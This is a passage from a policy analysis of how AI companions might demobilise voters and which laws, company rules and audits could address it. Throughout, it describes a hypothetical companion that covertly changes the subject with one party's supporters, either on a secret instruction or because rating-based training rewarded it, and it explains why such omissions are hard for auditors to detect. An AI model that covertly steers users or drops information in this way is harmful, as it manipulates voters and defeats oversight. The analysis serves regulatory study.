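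The best way to audit such a companion may be to ask its users. Carroll and colleagues suggest that platforms could ask people how they want to be influenced, and later whether they approve of how they have changed. A companion could ask a new user whether she wants to hear about meetings and deadlines when she complains about local politics. An auditor could then check whether the companion does what she asked, and wouldn't have to decide what is good for her. But companies may resist asking people whether they want to spend less time with their products.

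Real conversations would make audits much more realistic, but few people can or will share them. Min and colleagues started with 281 eligible people and used the histories of 22. Forcing users to share their histories would be worse than the problem it was meant to solve. A company could instead run the counts an outside auditor requests on its own records and release only the totals, much as Anthropic did when it reported how many conversations concerned elections. The auditor would have to trust the company to run the counts honestly.

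A change in what a companion says may hardly change what people do. Suppose that a million users each make two civic complaints a year, and that one suggestion in 20 leads to action. If the share of complaints that the companion answers by suggesting action falls from 30% to 24%, it will make 120,000 fewer suggestions, and users will write 6,000 fewer letters or attend 6,000 fewer meetings. If only one suggestion in 500 leads to action, the loss is 240. The audit would find the same drop in both cases, so it would take a trial to find out whether the change matters.

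### Whether hidden influence must show

Velez and colleagues are more hopeful about audits. They argue that covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot says, so outsiders could detect it by comparing its replies to the same messages over time.

They are largely right about persuasion. Their own chatbot brought up basic income in about 3.4% of conversations. If an honest chatbot never did, a single mention would be enough to detect the persuasion, and an auditor who read 87 ordinary conversations would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. She would need far fewer conversations if she asked about jobs or money. But she would have to recognize that the chatbot was pushing basic income, and her account would have to look like one the operator wanted to influence.

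Their argument is weaker for a companion that leaves things out. A single conversation can't reveal the omission, because a reply that doesn't mention a meeting looks like any other sympathetic reply. An auditor can detect it only by comparing conversations with those of another version or another group of users, or with an agreed standard. If every version of every companion has always changed the subject after a civic complaint, comparing them won't reveal the omission.

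An audit is weaker still when a companion lowers turnout only by being good company. An auditor could measure how warm the companion is and how long people stay, but it would be just as warm in conversations about novels or family, and nothing about its warmth would be specific to politics.

When a companion doesn't remind a user to vote, an auditor has no reply to examine. To find out whether the companion has stopped reminding one party's supporters, the auditor would need accounts that resemble supporters of both parties, each with months of ordinary conversation, and would have to keep them all running on polling day.

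## Which laws and company rules apply when nothing false is said

Three weeks before a council election, a company secretly instructs its AI companion to change the subject whenever supporters of one party bring up local politics. The woman who lives near the library supports that party, and each time she mentions the council, the companion sympathizes and asks about her sister.

The same thing could happen by accident. Suppose the company trained the companion on users' ratings, angry users rated it highly for changing the subject, and this party's supporters are angrier than other users. She would get the same replies, although nobody had told the companion to avoid politics.

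American law hardly covers either version. European law covers the deliberate one better, though mostly through rules on privacy and manipulation rather than elections.

### Election law

American election law mostly concerns false statements and threats. *State Regulation of Election Related Speech* (2021) counted 38 states with laws against false statements about elections, up from 16 in 2014. Including laws against fraud and intimidation brought the total to 48 states and the District of Columbia. Movement Advancement Project's *Protections Against Election Disinformation* lists only 12 states that specifically ban knowingly spreading false information about when, where and how to vote.

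States differ in how much the speaker has to know about whether a statement is false. Seventeen have laws that apply even to someone who had no reason to suspect it was false, according to a survey excerpted on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy. But these laws still require a false statement, and a question such as "How is your sister?" is not a statement.

A federal bill introduced in December 2011 came closer to applying. According to a witness's written answers to the Senate Judiciary Committee (2012), it covered messages meant to discourage someone from voting, which is what the company intends here. But the sender had to know that the information was false, and the bill never became law.

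The federal ban on voter intimidation can apply when nothing false is said, but only if somebody intimidates, threatens or coerces a voter, and a sympathetic companion does none of these. The company's instruction also falls outside both types of state law identified in *States Legislating Against Digital Deception* (Goldberg, 2025). Older state laws deal with suppression and intimidation, while newer ones deal with digital deception.

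Campaign finance law might apply if a candidate had asked for the company's help, because a free service to a campaign can count as a donation. It would be less useful against a company acting alone, because disclosure rules for independent spending generally concern messages about candidates, and this companion never mentions one.

Consumer protection law may be more promising. In October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI under such laws, alleging that ChatGPT had hurt children and deceived adults (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). A state could similarly argue that a company deceives its customers by selling them a friendly companion with a hidden political instruction, even if the companion tells no lies. That argument would be hard to make if the political effect were accidental, unless the company knew about it and kept quiet.

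### Europe's ban on manipulative AI

The closest thing to a law against the deliberate version is *Article 5* of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025. It bans AI systems that use "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", so a technique doesn't have to involve anything false. But several other conditions must also hold:

- The technique aims to distort people's behaviour materially, or has that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
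- It causes someone to take a decision that she would not otherwise have taken.
- The result causes significant harm to her, to another person or to a group, or is reasonably likely to.

The secret instruction could well count as a manipulative technique. It is less clear that it appreciably impairs anyone's ability to decide, since the woman can still read about the election elsewhere. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out that the European Commission's guidelines treat the causal link as a separate condition. That link is also difficult to prove, because if the companion kept two users in a hundred from voting, a regulator could not identify which users they were.

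Showing harm may be the biggest obstacle. The European Commission's Recital 29, which explains the ban, mentions important effects on physical health, psychological health and financial interests, and the law firm Freshfields describes the guidelines in similar terms. Missing a council election harms none of these. But the recital introduces its list with "in particular", which leaves room for other harms, and Article 5 also covers harm to groups. A party that lost a seat because of the instruction would have a better case than a user who had missed one vote.

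Article 5 could also apply to manipulation that nobody intended. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* don't require a human to have intended deception, only that the system uses manipulative techniques, according to a summary of the draft by DLA Piper (2025). A companion that learned, without anyone planning it, to make users feel guilty about leaving might therefore break the law. One that changes the subject because users like it probably wouldn't, since that is hard to call manipulative.

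The Future of Privacy Forum puts the maximum fine at €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, but describes enforcement as highly fragmented.

A second part of the AI Act fits the deliberate version better but does not apply yet. It lists systems intended to influence the outcome of an election as high-risk, and requires risk management, record-keeping and human oversight for them. An amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026, described in National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), postponed these duties. They now start on 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI*. The duties would not cover the accidental version, since nobody intended that companion to influence an election.

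The Act's transparency duties have applied since 2 August 2026, as COBALT's *Digital omnibus on AI* confirms. They require a company to tell people that they are talking to an AI, which the woman already knows, but not what instructions the AI has.

European privacy law may be the law that the deliberate version most clearly breaks. To steer only one party's supporters, the company has to infer each user's politics from her conversations. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation treats political opinions as especially sensitive, and a company normally needs explicit consent to use them. A regulator could act without showing that anyone didn't vote as a result. In the accidental version, though, the companion responds to anger and never has to classify anyone by party.

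Three other sets of European rules cover parts of the problem:

- The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms and search engines to assess and reduce risks to elections, including risks they create unintentionally. This is the best fit for the accidental version, but it covers only services that the Commission has designated, with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A companion app is likely to be too small, and a private conversation with an AI may not count as a platform at all.
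- Political advertising rules, which have applied since October 2025, require labels showing who paid for a message and restrict the use of personal data to target it. They assume that there is a message. A companion that avoids politics doesn't send one.
- The voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, lists harmful manipulation among the risks that developers of the most powerful models should assess. It specifically mentions long conversations and influence that people can't detect. But it concerns what a model could do to large populations, and its signatories are model developers. A small firm that builds a companion on someone else's model has made no such promise.

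### Laws written for companions

In the United States, laws on AI companions mostly concern children and suicide. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares the 12 laws that states had passed by September 2026. All 12 require companies to disclose that the companion is an AI and to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. Rules against emotional dependence generally protect only minors. The laws of New York, California and Hawaii were in force by then, and the other nine take effect in 2027.

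The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) is typical. An injured user can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, but only if the company fails to do something the law requires, such as publishing a suicide-prevention protocol. The company in the test case could meet every requirement and still steer users away from politics.

New York's first companion law also has a narrow definition. The text published by the New York State Senate defines a companion as a system that simulates a relationship by remembering its users, asking them unprompted questions about their emotions, and keeping up a conversation about personal matters. A general chatbot that discusses feelings only when users bring them up might fall outside this definition, although most companionship with AI takes place on general chatbots. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $15,000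 a day, according to Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*.

A second New York law, signed in October 2026, goes much further. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) bars companions from flattering minors, giving them opinions framed as the companion's own, encouraging them to isolate themselves, or using personal information they revealed more than 12 hours earlier. Following all these rules would remove most of what makes a product a companion. Because the law protects only people too young to vote, any effect on turnout will appear after they reach 18, much as early exposure to Italian entertainment television was linked to lower political interest in adulthood.

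California's newest law could extend protections designed for minors to voters, because companies must either determine every user's age or give everyone those protections (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*). *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that the same package of bills includes limits on chatbot sessions. Levy adds that independent auditors will have to check whether chatbot developers comply, though they will look for risks to children.

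China is the exception in regulating adults' emotional dependence on AI companions. Its rules took effect on 15 July 2026. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), they forbid companies to cater to users excessively in ways that create emotional dependence or damage their real relationships, or to design a companion to replace social interaction. Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* notes that no American statute protects adults in this way.

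| Law | In force in December 2026? | Disclosure that it is an AI | Dependence | Political influence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California, SB 243 | Yes | If users might otherwise be misled, and always for known minors | Break reminders for known minors | Not covered |
| New York, 2025 law | Yes | At the start and every three hours | Not covered | Not covered |
| New York, 2026 law | From 1 January 2027 | Companion may not pose as human to minors | Several bans, for minors only | Not covered directly |
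| China's measures | Yes | Yes | Bans for all ages | No rule on elections, but bans on subversive content |

China's rules can protect people's friendships, but they would do little to keep people politically active and could encourage companions to demobilize them. The rules ban content that incites "group confrontation" and require a companion to calm users who show extreme emotions. Ordinary irritation with a council is hardly extreme, but a cautious company might have its companion soothe any angry citizen and refuse to help her organize a protest.

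The rollout in China also shows how strict rules can hurt users. Doubao and Qwen, the country's two largest AI apps, shut down user-created personas with about ten days' notice. Just Security describes people mourning companions modelled on dead relatives, while smaller apps kept operating. If users moved to those apps, they lost a relationship and gained no protection from dependence. The fines are also small. Latham & Watkins put the maximum at 200,000 yuan, or about $30,000, even when a violation harms someone's life or health.

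### What companies forbid

Company rules address the test case more directly than most laws do. OpenAI's usage policies, as revised in October 2025, ban using its products for demobilization, political campaigning or election interference. Its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, rules out steering users towards a hidden agenda, including through selective emphasis and omission. It also says models should support users' ties with other people. A companion firm that built its product on an OpenAI model and gave it the secret instruction would clearly break these rules.

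Other developers' rules are narrower on this point. In 2025 Anthropic relaxed its restrictions on political uses of Claude but kept its bans on deceiving or disrupting democratic processes and on targeting voters. Singling out one party's supporters would probably count as targeting. Google's generative AI policy, from December 2024, bans misleading claims about democratic processes that are meant to deceive, so it doesn't cover a true remark or a change of subject. Meta's rules for its Llama models also focus on deception and disinformation, and Meta can't see what other firms do with Llama models they run on their own computers.

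AI companion companies have done more about dependence than about politics, and most of their measures apply to children. In November 2025, Character.AI stopped letting users under 18 have open-ended conversations with its characters.

All these policies let a developer cut off a customer that misuses its model, but the developer has to notice the misuse first, and nobody can cut off the developer. If OpenAI secretly told ChatGPT to avoid politics with one party's supporters, it would be breaking its own published promises, and users would have to rely on a consumer protection lawsuit or a whistleblower. Usage policies also do little about accidents, because they govern what customers try to do. A document like the Model Spec can help with accidents because it describes how the model should behave, whatever caused the problem, and testers can compare the model's replies with it.

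### Making companies publish their instructions

A rule requiring companies to publish a companion's instructions would directly address deliberate demobilization. Some companies already do this voluntarily. Anthropic publishes the standing instructions for its Claude apps, and xAI began publishing Grok's after the chatbot's "white genocide" remarks in May 2025.

Publishing the instructions takes little effort, though companies can reasonably object that it helps competitors and people who want to get around safety rules. The larger problem is that a dishonest company could publish one set of instructions and use another for some of its users, so there must also be a penalty for lying and somebody with the power to check. But a company that hid its real instructions this way would be making a false statement, which existing laws handle much better than a secret that breaks no disclosure rule.

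Disclosing a companion's instructions would not help when the demobilization is accidental, because no instruction caused it. Telling users what the company rewarded in training would be more informative, but few would infer from "we trained it on ratings" that the companion might change the subject when they complain about the council.

### Giving researchers data

Researchers would have a much better chance of finding an accidental effect if they could see how companions respond to thousands of real complaints about politics. The Digital Services Act already lets approved researchers request data from very large platforms. Extending that right to conversations with companions would be harder to justify, because people tell companions things they tell nobody else. Removing names wouldn't be enough protection, because someone could still identify a woman from what she had said about her job,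 her sister and the library at the end of her road.

Companies could instead run the counts themselves and release only totals, with legal penalties for false results. Regulators could start by asking only how often the companion suggests an action after a political complaint and after a private one. Researchers would learn less this way than from reading conversations, but users would have no reason to stop confiding in the companion.

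### Reminding everyone to vote

A company could remind every adult user of the election date and link to an official guide. Experiments have shown that reminders raise turnout, so reminding only some users could change the result, and reminding everyone would prevent that. It would also help when a companion demobilizes a user by accident, since a user whose companion always changes the subject from politics would still hear that there is an election.

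But a voting reminder that treats everyone equally can still favour one party. If it worked as well as Facebook's did in 2012, it would bring out about 2,400 extra voters per million users. If users preferred one party by 60% to 40%, and the extra voters split the same way, that party would gain a net 480 votes. This imbalance isn't a good reason to keep voters uninformed, but a company with mostly young or urban users should expect complaints about it.

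Requiring these reminders by law would raise a free speech problem in the United States, where courts are wary of laws that force private companies to speak. A voluntary industry standard would avoid this problem. It would also be easier to check than most company promises, because anyone who didn't get the reminder could report it.

### Encouraging human company

Break reminders are the most common remedy for heavy use, but they probably reach few of the users of concern. California requires one every three hours for known minors, and China requires one after two hours of continuous use. Someone who uses Character.AI for 93 minutes a day, the average, would not get either reminder.

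A companion could instead suggest human company when the subject arises, for instance by asking a lonely user whether she has told her sister how she feels. This targets social substitution directly without involving politics. Some users would find it patronizing, and it could be cruel to someone who has nobody to call. The prompts would also need a limit. Researchers could test them on volunteers before any legislature required them. The tests should count time spent with friends as well as ask about loneliness.

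Vague legal duties could make companions worse. CCIA, a technology industry group, argued in *Comments on NY S 9051 A 10379* (2026) that an earlier version of New York's bill might prevent basic public health warnings because it banned encouraging users to isolate themselves. The Business Council of New York State objected in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* that a draft would have stopped chatbots from saying "I", and legislators dropped that ban. Both groups represent businesses with an interest in looser rules, but these objections were reasonable.

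A law against "discouraging civic participation" would have the same fault. A company couldn't know whether its companion was allowed to tell a tired user on polling day that she deserved a quiet night. The safest response would be to stop the companion from discussing anything related to elections, which would add to the silence about politics that the law was meant to prevent.

### The right to ignore politics

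Many people use a companion to get away from the news, and they are entitled to. A company should be free to sell one that never discusses politics, as long as it says so and treats all its customers the same. Deliberate demobilization is wrong because the company hides its instruction to the companion and applies it only to one party's supporters.

Legislators could ban companies from secretly changing how a companion treats users based on their political views. A prosecutor would not have to prove that anything was false or that anyone had become less politically active, and companies could still offer comfort, stay out of politics or let users choose. The ban would not cover unintended differences in treatment. That is probably right for an offence that is criminal or carries heavy penalties, since the company may not know what its companion is doing.

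When the harm is accidental, a setting that lets users choose whether to hear about local meetings and elections would be a better remedy than a penalty. If the woman says no, the companion should not bring up either subject, even on polling day. The only exception should be any election notice that the company shows to everyone, which she should also be able to switch off.
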